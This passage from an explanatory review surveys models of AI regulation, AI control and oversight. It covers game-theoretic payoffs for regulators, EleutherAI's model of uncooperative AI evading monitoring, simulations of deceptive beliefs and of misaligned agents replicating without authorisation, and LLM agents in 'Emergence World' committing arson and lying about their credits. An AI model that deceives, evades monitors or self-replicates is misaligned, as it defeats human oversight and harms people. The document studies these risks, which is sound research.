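The remedy would depend on why a reviewer fails. Shorter shifts would help a tired reviewer but would do little for one who has lost the skill or trusts the AI too much.

### A payoff table and a rule for copying

Even an attentive regulator may fail to enforce the rules, because enforcement costs money. Evolutionary game theory can model this. Each actor follows one of a few strategies and earns a payoff that depends on what the others do, and successful strategies spread as actors copy them.

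In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model three populations: users, who either trust and adopt an AI system or do not; developers, who build safe or unsafe AI; and regulators, who either enforce safety rules or do not. Each encounter involves one member of each population. The table below shows what they earn when the user adopts. The values come from the paper's runs with cheap regulation, except for the user's loss of 1 from unsafe AI, which is invented here for illustration.

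| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | −1 | 4 | 4 |

If the user adopts, the developer and the regulator each gain a payoff of 4. Safe development reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5, and an unsafe developer loses 1.5 as a penalty if the regulator enforces. Enforcement reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.5, and by another 0.5 when there is a developer to punish. If the user doesn't adopt, nobody gains anything, but developers and regulators still lose the amounts for any safety work or enforcement they have chosen.

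The actors don't work out their best move from the table. From time to time, one of them compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of its own population and copies that member's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*s* × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the other member's payoff minus its own, and *s* sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. Suppose that every regulator enforces and every user adopts. An unsafe developer earning 2.5 meets a safe one earning 3.5, so the difference is 1. With *s* = 0.1, the value that Alalawi and colleagues use, the unsafe developer switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or 52.5%. In the opposite encounter, the safe developer becomes unsafe with probability 47.5%. With *s* = 5 the two figures would be 99.3% and 0.7%, and with *s* = 0 both would be 50%.

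Even a slight preference, 52.5% to 47.5%, has a large effect after many encounters. Under these payoffs, if one developer in a population of 100 unsafe developers switches to safe development by chance, the probability that safe development eventually spreads to all 100 is about 9.5%. It would be 1% if developers copied each other regardless of payoffs. The probability that unsafe development spreads from a single developer to an entire safe population is about one in 200,000.

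Alalawi and colleagues analyse the game with an average-level model and with a model of 100 separate actors in each population, who copy strategies and occasionally switch at random. For the second model, they calculate how much time the process spends in each state in the long run instead of running it many times.

With the payoffs in the table, regulation fails. A regulator earns more by not enforcing, whatever the developer does, so enforcement dies out. Unsafe developers then earn 4 and safe ones 3.5, so safe development dies out too. Users abandon AI if unsafe systems harm them, but keep using it if those systems still bring some benefit. A heavier penalty for developers would not help, because regulators would still earn more by not imposing it.

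### Paying regulators to look

Governments could reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. Alalawi and colleagues found that this can produce some safe development, but it may not last. In one set of runs, the reward exceeded the cost of punishment by 1.5, and enforcement cost 0.5. If all users adopt AI, regulators then gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers gain from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Enforcement therefore makes developers safer until too few unsafe ones remain for regulators to gain from catching them. Regulators then stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns. From some starting points, users never come to trust AI, and the rewards have no effect because they depend on adoption.

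Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, look more closely at how to pay regulators. They model a regulatory market, a proposal in which governments require AI companies to hire licensed private regulators. Their game has two populations, regulators and companies, with the government as a fixed set of rules. A regulator either invests in good detection, at a cost of 1, or detects nothing. Companies compete to bring a new AI capability to market, and those that skip safety work move faster but risk a disaster. A company can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when it sees that its regulator has invested in good detection.

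The government can pay regulators a bounty for catching unsafe companies. Alternatively, it can pay every regulator but withdraw the payment from any that failed to catch an unsafe company, a scheme Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives. The table below shows a regulator's earnings when the payment is 1.2 and good detection catches an unsafe company 60% of the time.

| Companies | Payment scheme | Regulator with good detection | Regulator with no detection |
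|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under good detection | Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Safe only under good detection | Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | Bounty | −0.28 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | Vigilant | −0.57 | 0 |

The bounty fails when companies adapt to their regulator, because the better a regulator deters unsafe behaviour, the fewer companies it catches and the less it earns. In the simulations, regulators stopped investing in good detection, and companies behaved as if there were no regulatory market. Vigilant incentives reward deterrence, and under them many regulators invested, though not all. If poor regulators detect nothing, the payment has to exceed the extra cost of good detection, which is 1 in this model.

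Safe development also depends on how companies react. If they were always unsafe, a payment of 1.2 would not persuade regulators to invest under either scheme. The payment would have to exceed about 1.7 under the bounty and 2.8 under vigilant incentives. Bova and colleagues also found that a detection rate of around 60% did best in their setting, because higher rates also deterred companies from taking risks that were worthwhile for society.

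Vigilant incentives also depend on the government finding out when a regulator has missed something. In the payoff table, it always does. Suppose instead it discovers only a fraction *m* of such failures. A regulator with no detection then keeps the payment *g* with probability 1 − *m*, and good detection pays only if *g* × *m* exceeds 1. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of the failures. If it discovered half, it would have to pay more than 2. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme requires strong government monitoring. Part of the cost of checking therefore moves from the private regulator to the state.

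### Users who check

Users can also put pressure on regulators. In another version of their game, Alalawi and colleagues let users see regulators' reputations and refuse AI overseen by a regulator with a bad one. A regulator that doesn't enforce then loses its income from adoption, which gives it a reason to keep enforcing even when every developer is safe. That income is 4 times the share of users who adopt on this condition, so an eighth of users is enough to cover an enforcement cost of 0.5, but even all of them can't cover a cost of 5. In the simulations, likewise, safe development and trust became established at a cost of 0.5, but conditional trust could not secure them at a cost of 5.

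In this version, users learn a regulator's reputation for free. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes users pay to check. Its game has users and developers, with a fixed penalty for unsafe development instead of regulators. Each user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the AI and some never do. Others check every round and stop using the AI if it was unsafe. A fourth group checks only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds, which cuts its checking costs by more than half when the developer is safe. A fifth group loses interest after three unsafe rounds and checks only occasionally to see whether the developer has improved.

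Bashir and colleagues conclude that widespread use of safe AI arises when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and the cost of checking is low enough for users to do it occasionally. But the penalty has to exceed the cost of safety only when nobody checks. In some of their simulations, developers became safe with a penalty of only 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from each user who adopts the AI. An unsafe one earns 3.9 per round from users who never check, but an average of only 0.39 from those who do, because they leave after the first round. If everyone uses the AI at least once, safe development therefore earns more as long as more than about 11% of users check.

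Checking is hard to sustain, though, because any user whose developer is safe wastes money on it. In the average-level version, with the penalty at 0.1, developers quickly became safe when the checking cost was low. At a checking cost of 0.5, behaviour cycled. Users checked less, some developers became unsafe, and checking became more common again. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and the users then stopped using AI.

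Users who check also protect those who don't, but they get nothing in return in the game. This strengthens the case for subsidising checks, for instance by publishing audits. Bashir and colleagues recommend policies that make checking cheaper.

### Do firms and regulators imitate one another?

In the model by Bova and colleagues, a company chooses its safety policy by comparing itself with a random competitor. This is easy to doubt for large AI companies, which the researchers acknowledge may be more forward-looking than small ones and less inclined to imitate. The population sizes are also a problem. The model has 50 companies and 50 regulators, but only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced AI, and a country's sole AI regulator has no domestic peer to copy.

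The modellers reply that imitation is a useful first approximation. It lets them study actors who have incomplete information and reason imperfectly, and Bova and colleagues point to its close links with agent-based models and with learning by trial and error. They also expect companies and regulators to be so uncertain about new technology that they will experiment and copy what works. In a simple sensitivity analysis, their results held when they made the actors more or less inclined to copy success.

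Bova and colleagues provide better support by also working out what a regulator would do if it could foresee how companies would respond, instead of imitating others. Under the bounty, it would choose not to invest, just as the imitators did. Under vigilant incentives, it would invest wherever good detection made companies safe, whereas some of the imitators did not. With foresight, the case against bounties therefore still holds, and vigilant incentives look slightly better.

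Bashir and colleagues replaced imitation with trial and error. They simulated 100 users and 100 developers as separate agents, each learning only from its own payoffs. A low checking cost again led to safe development and a high one to unsafe development, but safety collapsed at a higher cost than under imitation. Most developers were still safe at a cost of 1, and the collapse came only at 2. This threshold depended on how the agents learned. When they experimented more, 56% of developers remained safe even at a cost of 2. When they learned faster and experimented less, all developers were unsafe at a cost of 1. The direction of the effect seems fairly robust, but a policymaker could not use these models to decide how low the checking cost has to be. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play a similar game between users, developers and regulators.

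None of these variations tests the payoffs. The regulators in the game care only about their income and costs, so they stop enforcing as soon as it becomes unprofitable. A public agency may keep inspecting because the law requires it or because its staff believe in the work. It may also hold back under political pressure when enforcement would be profitable. Including those motives would change the payoffs, and therefore the conditions under which safe development survives, however the actors learn.

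## Modelling how uncooperative behaviour spreads from one AI generation to the next

Unlike the models described so far, David Johnston's 2026 model of "AI governability" for EleutherAI includes AI systems helping to build their successors, so flawed systems can pass on their flaws. It tracks averages rather than individual agents, so it is not an agent-based model.

### Two pools of labour

The model covers the labour that goes into building future AI. People supply a constant amount, and AI systems supply a growing amount. EleutherAI divides the AI labour into a cooperative and an uncooperative pool, and *q* is again the uncooperative share. The split is by task rather than by system, so a system that acts uncooperatively in 5% of its tasks contributes 5% of its work to the uncooperative pool. Cooperative work tends to lead to more cooperative successors, and uncooperative work to more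 uncooperative ones.

One of the two sources of new uncooperative labour in this model is leakage, in which people and cooperative AI systems produce it by accident, for instance by overlooking training data that rewards cheating. In the central case, 6.2% of what they produce is uncooperative for this reason before any fixes. Leakage only adds uncooperative labour, because carelessness is unlikely to make an uncooperative system cooperative.

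The other source is self-propagation, in which uncooperative labour produces more of itself, either deliberately or because new systems inherit old training methods. EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative and cooperative labour propagate themselves equally effectively. One reason is that each side could copy any strategy that worked for the other, though EleutherAI does not consider this reason decisive.

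If *h* is the amount of human labour per unit of AI labour, uncooperative production before fixes is

*G* = 0.062 × (1 − *q* + *h*) + *q*.

With equal reproduction and one-way leakage, the uncooperative share would rise to 100% if nobody intervened. Only fixing holds it back.

### Noticing is not fixing

Developers can fix only the misbehaviour they have noticed, and they don't fix all of it immediately. EleutherAI therefore tracks three accumulated stocks. The first, *b*, is misbehaviour that developers have documented but not yet fixed, and the second, *s*, is misbehaviour they have fixed. The third, *e*, is evasion, meaning everything that keeps misbehaviour from being noticed. Some evasion is deliberate, and the rest arises because larger and more automated systems are harder to monitor.

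Observability, the share of uncooperative behaviour that developers notice, is (*b* + *s*)/(*b* + *s* + *e*). The fixed fraction, *f*, is the share they stop, *s*/(*b* + *s* + *e*). In the central case, observability starts at 50% and the fixed fraction at 28%.

Fixes catch the same fraction *f* of uncooperative work whether it comes from leakage or self-propagation, so uncooperative production is *U* = (1 − *f*)*G*. Some fixes destroy the work they catch, as when a filter blocks an AI system's answer, while others, such as retraining, turn it into cooperative work. EleutherAI assumes that 70% of the caught work is destroyed, so total production is *T* = 1 + *h* − 0.7*fG*.

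With the central values filled in, and two constants that are within about 1% of 1 rounded to 1, the whole model is:

```
change in q = 1.75 × (U/T − q)
change in h = −h
change in b = (1 − q + h)/T − 1.27b − b
change in s = 1.27b − s
change in e = (T + 2q)/T − e
```

In the first line, the uncooperative share moves towards the uncooperative share of new production. The factor of 1.75 reflects how quickly new AI systems replace old ones. In the third line, people and cooperative AI systems document misbehaviour, and in the fourth, documented problems are fixed at a rate of 1.27. In the last line, evasion grows with total production, and uncooperative labour adds to it twice as fast as the same amount of cooperative labour adds to monitoring. EleutherAI bases some of these values on published audits and others, including the factor of two, on judgement.

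The final term in each of the last three lines represents dilution. The stocks are amounts per unit of AI labour, so a set of monitoring tools that stays the same size covers a smaller share of the work as AI labour grows.

### A clock that counts growth

The changes above are per unit of σ = ln(*A*/*A*₀), which the model uses instead of months to measure time. Here *A* is current AI labour and *A*₀ is AI labour at the start, so σ rises by about 0.69 each time AI labour doubles. The model starts with five units of human labour for every unit of AI labour, so the two are equal at σ = ln 5 ≈ 1.6, after 2.3 doublings. At EleutherAI's central estimate of one doubling every five months, that takes about a year.

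With this clock, EleutherAI doesn't have to forecast how fast AI will develop. Suppose a common factor *g* sets the pace at which both pools grow. Ignoring the replacement of old systems, the uncooperative share changes at a rate of *g*(*U* − *qT*) per month, while the clock advances at *gT* per month. Dividing the first rate by the second gives *U*/*T* − *q*, which doesn't depend on *g*. The share therefore goes through the same sequence of values whether AI develops quickly or slowly, but at a different speed.

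The cancellation works only if everything else speeds up along with AI labour, and the fix rate may not. Its value of 1.27 comes from comparing the five-month doubling time with evidence that known misbehaviour halves about every four months. If AI labour doubled every three months and fixing took as long as before, the rate would be 3/4, or 0.75. With the other central values unchanged, the uncooperative share in the equations would then climb towards 100% without settling at a lower level, although the last part of the climb would be extremely slow. EleutherAI makes a similar point about turnover, which could fall behind if some steps in replacing AI systems have to happen at a human pace.

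### Why the central case ends at 25%

In the central case, the uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high-risk, but acknowledges that the exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The table compares the starting values with the settled values, most of which come from solving the equations above.

| | Start | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour per unit of AI labour | 5 | Almost 0 |
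| Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% | 25% |
| Uncooperative behaviour that developers notice | 50% | 34% |
| Uncooperative behaviour that they have fixed | 28% | 19% |
| New uncooperative labour that comes from leakage, before fixes | 88% | 16% |
| New uncooperative labour that comes from self-propagation, before fixes | 12% | 84% |

The last two rows explain most of the rise. At the start, people do most of the work, and most of what they produce is cooperative, so self-propagation contributes little. As AI labour grows, leakage from AI systems replaces leakage from people at the same rate, but human work no longer dilutes the uncooperative pool's self-propagation. If observability stayed at 50%, the share would still settle at about 16%. Observability falls because a larger uncooperative pool produces more evasion and leaves less cooperative labour for monitoring, and this fall accounts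 for the rest of the rise.

The share rises slowly. It passes 10% when AI labour is about ten times human labour, roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal if AI labour keeps doubling every five months. It passes 20% only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour, more than five years after the two are equal. Every rate in the model stays constant, which is hard to believe over so much growth, so the early direction of the curve deserves more attention than its final level.

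EleutherAI also looked for single changes that would keep the central case below 10%. The last two rows below follow from the same equations but are not among its published results.

| Change to the central case | Settled uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Half the leakage | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative labour propagates 30% less effectively | About 10% |
| Three times the monitoring | About 10% |
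| Six times the fix rate | About 10% |
| An extremely high fix rate | About 8% |
| Twice the monitoring and twice the fix rate | About 8% |
| Twice the leakage | 100% |

Faster fixing has limited effect because developers can't fix what they haven't noticed. Once the stocks have settled, the share of documented misbehaviour that has been fixed is ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the fix rate. Multiplying the central fix rate by six raises this share from 56% to 88%. More monitoring gives developers more misbehaviour to fix, so doubling both monitoring and the fix rate does better than multiplying the fix rate alone by six.

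EleutherAI concludes that safety work receives too little investment and suggests roughly tripling it relative to AI development. Safety work would then have to keep growing as development grows. The model probably understates the effort this would take, because its monitors never flag cooperative work by mistake, whereas a real developer who tripled monitoring would also spend time on false alarms. On the other hand, developers in the model never change course, even when they observe a sharp rise in misbehaviour. The model also leaves out precautions, such as restricting what an AI system can do, that limit harm without anyone having to notice misbehaviour first.

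### Which results survive different assumptions

To allow for uncertainty, EleutherAI drew seven parameters at random many times and ran the model with each set. In 35% of the runs, the uncooperative share ended below 10%. That figure depends on the chosen ranges and is not the probability of a good outcome. About 82% of draws took AI leakage from between 0.006 and 0.22. The rest took it from a tail reaching 0.95, which represents worlds in which alignment is very hard. With these ranges, leakage is low enough to give the central case a good outcome in roughly 37% of draws, so different assumptions about leakage could change the 35% figure substantially.

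The results also depend on the range chosen for self-propagation. EleutherAI says it has no strong reason to favour either pool, but it sampled the relative strength of uncooperative propagation from 0.85 to 1.35. This range averages 1.1, which gives uncooperative labour a slight advantage, and it excludes the 30% disadvantage that would bring the central case down to the 10% line.

Some findings depend much less on these choices. Changing only the human side of the model (the initial uncooperative share, leakage from human work, or how good people are at monitoring) does not prevent failure in the central case, because EleutherAI assumes that the human workforce never grows, so human labour shrinks to almost nothing relative to AI labour. The rate at which new systems replace old ones affects only how soon the uncooperative share settles. Whether fixes destroy or redirect the work they catch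 makes little difference. EleutherAI also finds that leakage and self-propagation affect the outcome more than the balance between evasion and monitoring does.

The model also has no single moment of handover at which control is won or lost, and nothing changes abruptly when AI labour overtakes human labour. EleutherAI acknowledges that this smoothness is partly built in, since a sudden jump in leakage would produce a sudden failure. Such a jump resembles the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which one new AI system is far more misaligned than its predecessor. EleutherAI represents this change by raising leakage to 0.9. Holding the uncooperative share to just over 10% would then take about thirty times the fix rate and thirty times the monitoring.

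Endings at 25% and at 100% are both best read as failures to keep the uncooperative share low, because EleutherAI built the model for a world in which cooperative labour vastly outweighs uncooperative labour. The equations leave out that a large uncooperative pool could attack the cooperative one instead of merely hiding from it, and that developers could run out of capacity to respond.

### Variation over time and between systems

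In the standard model, leakage and self-propagation stay constant within each run. In reality, uncooperative AI might discover an effective way to propagate and benefit from it until developers block it. EleutherAI therefore let both rates fluctuate and counted the runs that ended below 10%.

| Size of fluctuations | Few extreme swings | More frequent extreme swings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
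| Moderate (20%) | 29% | 25% |
| High (40%) | 27% | 20% |

Fluctuations do harm because good periods don't make up for bad ones. Halving leakage in the central case lowers the settled share by about 15 percentage points, but doubling it leaves no resting point below 100%. A run that is already safe gains little from a good period, while a bad one can make it unsafe. EleutherAI calls this analysis exploratory, partly because the model doesn't represent the sudden loss of control that a bad period might cause.

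These fluctuations affect a whole pool at once, but differences between AI systems can also matter, as they did in the oversight model. Suppose half of the uncooperative labour reproduces at a rate of 0.5 and half at 1.5, and successors inherit their predecessor's rate exactly. The average rate is 1, as in the central case. After one generation, the labour with the higher rate makes up 75% of the pool and the average is 1.25. After two generations, it makes up 90% and the average is 1.4, whereas a model with a fixed rate would still use 1.

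Exact inheritance is an extreme assumption. EleutherAI gives the example of an attacker who corrupts a dataset and so changes some of the next system's answers. Those answers don't corrupt other datasets, so the trait spreads only once. EleutherAI suggests splitting each pool into five classes with different propagation rates, but this would add many parameters with little data to set them. An agent-based model could instead let each simulated system pass on an imperfect copy of its own rate, though the modeller would still need evidence about how much systems differ and how faithfully they copy.

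In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates individual AI models, each with its own set of "beliefs". Each belief has two numbers: how well it scores on an alignment test and how much good or harm it really does. A belief that scores well but does harm counts as deceptive. Models with higher test scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation, and in some versions of the simulation the copies also mutate.

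In one version without mutation, 10% of the available beliefs came from a deceptive cluster. By the end, deceptive beliefs made up an average of 32% of the population's beliefs, with a standard deviation of about six percentage points across runs. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the final count also includes beliefs from other clusters that happen to score well and do harm. But the simulation shows how deceptive beliefs might gain an advantage in spreading. Beliefs in the deceptive cluster scored as well on average as benign ones and better than neutral ones, so selection by test score helped them displace the neutral ones. EleutherAI would have to enter that advantage by hand. Eicher found that deception fell significantly only when the same simulation combined improving evaluators, adaptive tests and mutating models.

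### When the number of agents matters

Because EleutherAI's equations use shares, they give the same result for a hundred AI agents as for a million. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use another average-level model to study when a group's size matters. They consider a group of misaligned agents that tries to set up more agents without authorisation while losing members, for instance because defenders shut them down or their computing budgets run out.

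If the agents act independently, the group's size does not affect whether it grows, because doubling the number of agents doubles both additions and losses. The group grows only if each agent's chance of success exceeds a critical level, which equals the fraction of agents lost in each period divided by the number an agent adds when it succeeds.

If agents work together, a larger group may have a better chance of success, so a small group can shrink while a larger group of identical agents grows. The dividing line is the critical population size, at which additions just balance losses. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. The critical size is lower when agents are more capable or gain more from collaboration, and higher when shutdowns are faster.

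Crawley and Tanaka give an example with invented values in which a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents. A group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to break even, so it shrinks. It would break even at the critical size of about 463 agents. Doubling the group to 32 would raise the success rate only to about 12%, a difference that a short series of tests could easily miss. A laboratory that tested only small groups might conclude that the agents were safe at any scale. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing group sizes gradually under controlled conditions and repeating the measurements for each new generation of AI models.

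The threshold depends heavily on how well large groups cooperate. If each additional agent contributes somewhat less useful work than the last, the critical size in the example rises from 463 to about 1,714. If communication limits what the group can achieve, there may be no critical size, in which case groups of every size shrink. If crowding makes very large groups less effective, they shrink as small groups do, and only groups of intermediate size grow. The basic version also assumes that defenders remove the same fraction of agents whatever the group's size, although a large group might be easier to detect.

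Crawley and Tanaka call their work a "toy theory" and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16. The results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents are consistent with their curve, but would also fit many other curves that give very different predictions for thousands of agents.

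### Does misbehaviour propagate itself today?

The main objection to EleutherAI's forecast is that most of today's misbehaviour doesn't cause more misbehaviour in later systems. When an AI system cheats on a coding test, that doesn't make its successor more likely to cheat. EleutherAI accepts this, but calibrates the model as if all observed misbehaviour were self-propagating, which it calls a crude way to represent its expectation that more of it will become so.

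EleutherAI calculates that if only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the uncooperative pool would end at about 1.5% of AI labour instead of 25%. The other nine-tenths would continue but would not build up from one generation to the next. If the self-propagating share is too small to measure, as it was in Google DeepMind's audits, the pool would be smaller still. On this view, EleutherAI's central case describes what might happen after a change that has not yet taken place.

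Experiments on inheritance give the objection some support. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained words and used the rest to train a fresh copy of the original model, which then generated the numbers for training the next copy. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, averaged over three chains. Vo and colleagues also describe experiments by Roe and colleagues (2026) on seven traits, which mostly faded or held steady over repeated training. In the rare cases where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

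After the first generation, the owl preference lost about 10% of its strength per step. If uncooperative labour propagated 10% less effectively than cooperative labour, EleutherAI's equations would still settle at about 16%. The comparison is loose because every model in a chain learned only from its predecessor's numbers, whereas a real AI system learns from many sources, which might dilute a trait. The owl-loving models also had no reason to pass their preference on, whereas a model with a goal might. Current AI systems do not generally pursue misaligned goals, but when Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) induced such goals in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, later agents sometimes inherited and acted on them.

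Inheritance may also be easy to miss. Vo and colleagues had trained every generation with the same default instructions. When they removed those instructions and asked the tenth-generation models the same questions, none mentioned owls. Yet the models' internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with the preference. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model made it mention owls in some answers, even without the default instructions. An auditor who looked only at behaviour, in only one setting, could have concluded that the trait had died out.

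## Simulations whose agents are language models

An agent in the oversight model copies its peers with a set probability, and Turan's reviewer tires according to a set curve. In a language-model simulation, a language model determines how each agent reacts.

### One turn of the loop

Such a simulation typically repeats a short cycle:

```
repeat until the simulation ends:
    pick the agent whose turn it is
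    prompt = the agent's role and the rules of its world
             + memories from earlier turns
             + what the agent can observe now
             + the actions open to it
    action = the language model's reply to the prompt
    if the world allows the action, carry it out
    save what happened in the agent's memory
```

The language model keeps nothing between calls, so the prompt has to contain everything the agent is supposed to remember. Long histories take up too much room, so many programs instead store summaries written by the model. A mistake in a summary can then reappear as a fact in every later turn. For example, if a simulated reviewer approves a faulty change and records "checked the login code, no problems", the next week's prompt will include that note but not the code.

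In some simulations, ordinary program code updates the simulated world, for instance by subtracting a payment from one account and adding it to another. An outsider can later check an agent's claims against the record this leaves. In other simulations, a second language model writes a description of what happens next, which can include events that no agent caused.

### What the modeller gains and loses

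A reviewer played by a language model might complain to a manager, ask a colleague for help or approve the whole backlog unread. That makes these simulations useful for finding failure mechanisms the modeller hasn't thought of.

The main practical drawback of using language models as agents is that researchers can run the simulation fewer times. One run of the oversight model with 1,000 agents and 100 steps involves 100,000 agent updates, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds, so a modeller can try hundreds of settings. If a language model made each choice, the same run would need 100,000 calls to the model. Researchers therefore settle for few runs and few settings. To save time and money, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* tested only some of the reward values from the earlier theoretical study and tried different personalities in only one version of its game.

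Any sentence in the prompt may also affect the result. In the oversight model, anyone can calculate what happens when β falls from 0.05 to 0.03, but to find the effect of deleting a sentence from a prompt, the modeller has to run the simulation again. An agent can give a reason for its choice, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe what produced the action. Repeating a simulation exactly may become impossible too, because companies withdraw old language models.

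### Five simulated towns

Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, ran a language-model simulation of a small town for 15 days (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*). The town has more than 40 places, and its ten agents can choose from over 120 actions. Each agent has a role, such as risk researcher or conflict mediator. Agents lose energy constantly and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and earns more by convincing the others that it has achieved something. Agents can also propose laws, which pass with 70% support. Program code keeps the accounts and blocks actions the simulation doesn't allow, such as voting anywhere but the town hall.

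The company compared five such worlds with the same roles, rules and starting resources. In four of them, all ten agents ran on a single language model. In the fifth, two agents ran on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini.

The table counts successful punches, thefts and arsons as crimes. The figures for survival and confirmed lies, and Claude's crime total of zero, come from Akkil and colleagues. The other crime totals come from press reports: Fortune (2026) for Grok, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* for Gemini, Gizmodo for GPT-5-mini, and alphai.cz (2026), which took its figure from the company's chart, for the mixed world.

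| World | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within a week) | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 4 |

Grok's agents committed 183 crimes in four days and Gemini's committed 683 in fifteen, so both groups averaged about 46 a day. Gemini's total is higher because its agents lived longer.

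Crime doesn't explain which towns died out. All ten Gemini agents survived despite hundreds of crimes, while GPT-5-mini's town died out after only two. Gizmodo reports that the GPT-5-mini agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive. Their low crime count seems to reflect incompetence rather than good behaviour, since an agent that does almost nothing will commit few crimes.

The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed lies, with 18. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had run out of credits and was about to shut down, while the accounts showed that it still had some. To find lies, the company had a language model flag suspicious actions and then checked the flags against the town's records. It confirmed only 12 of 28 flags in the mixed world and 5 of 16 in the Gemini world, partly because the language model had flagged truthful reports of theft and arson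 as fabrications. A lie told to five neighbours counts five times, so the confirmed counts can exceed the number of separate lies. The Claude world's 29 flags came from only about six episodes. Eleven of those flags were for messages in experiments that the agents had openly set up to see whether false claims would spread, and the company excluded them from the 18.

### What a few runs can support

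Akkil and colleagues say that they ran each world several times with broadly the same outcome, and they report one representative run of each. They make no statistical claim about which language model is best. A small number of runs leaves wide uncertainty even when the outcomes agree. If "several" meant five, for example, and Grok's town had only a 55% chance of collapsing in each run, it would still collapse in all five about one time in twenty.

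Having ten agents in each world doesn't make up for this, because the agents react to one another and a single early act could shape much of what comes later. In the reported Grok run, one agent punched another within hours of the start, the victim hit back at once, and threats and theft followed within 90 minutes.

The company's most interesting claim about the mixed world is that agents take on the norms of those around them, which Akkil and colleagues call normative drift. Their main example is Kade, an agent running on Claude that committed no violations in the Claude-only world. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home and the library. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice, and committed no other violations in 4,122 actions. This looks more like retaliation than drift. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude-only world, and Kade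 might have reacted the same way there if somebody had.

Grok's agents offer better support, since violations fell from 4.6% of their actions in the Grok-only world to 0.4% in the mixed one. But there were only three of them, and they had fewer neighbours likely to retaliate. Each also kept one role throughout, so the effect of the role is hard to separate from that of the language model. Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the mixed world's violations, while the third committed only three violations.

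The number of crimes in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. alphai.cz links the levelling-off to the deaths of seven agents, who could commit no more crimes. The counts are also uncertain. The chart's total is 352, but the company's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The same breakdown lists 28 arsons by Flora, whereas the written account of Flora's campaign gives 56. Differences of less than twofold between worlds therefore deserve little weight.

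### A town where arson is on the menu

All of these agents could commit arson because the company had given them an action for it. The instructions forbade violence, theft and arson, but also gave agents reasons to consider them. Agents had to keep up their "influence", and the prompt listed punching as one way to do so, while also stating that physical violence was criminal. The company described arson as an extreme crime, to be used only by a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The conflict mediator's role was to create conflict, including through physical confrontation.

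Akkil and colleagues explain that they included the criminal actions to create moral dilemmas. Given the same instructions, the four language models resolved those dilemmas very differently. The results are much weaker evidence of how often an agent would do harm in an office, where no prompt suggests punching someone to gain influence. Running the Gemini town again with only the line about punching removed would be one way to find out how much the wording contributed.

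The company also has a commercial interest in how businesses try to control agents. Verdict quotes the company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, as saying that no amount of safeguards within the language models will keep such systems predictable, and that they need a separate safety layer based on formal verification (mathematical proof that a system stays within set limits). The five worlds don't test this, because they differ only in the language model and none includes the proposed layer. The Claude world is some evidence against Nitta's claim, since its agents committed no crimes with only their training and the written prohibitions to restrain them. A layer that checks actions could have prevented arson but would have had more trouble with the lies, which agents told in ordinary conversation.

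Another explanation, from Wang's *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), is that agent software flags dangerous actions but carries them out anyway. However, the supporting experiments involve attacks on other agents, and Wang calls Emergence World only a "motivating analogy".

Outside researchers who spoke to Live Science saw value in the project but warned against reading it as a forecast. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University called it a way to stress-test a range of possibilities, and added that open-ended worlds make causes harder to isolate. Adrian Kosowski of the company Pathway AI said that such tests become science only when researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain the sudden changes they observe. Emergence AI has released its prompts and logs, which should help other researchers try to do this.

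### A government run by a narrator

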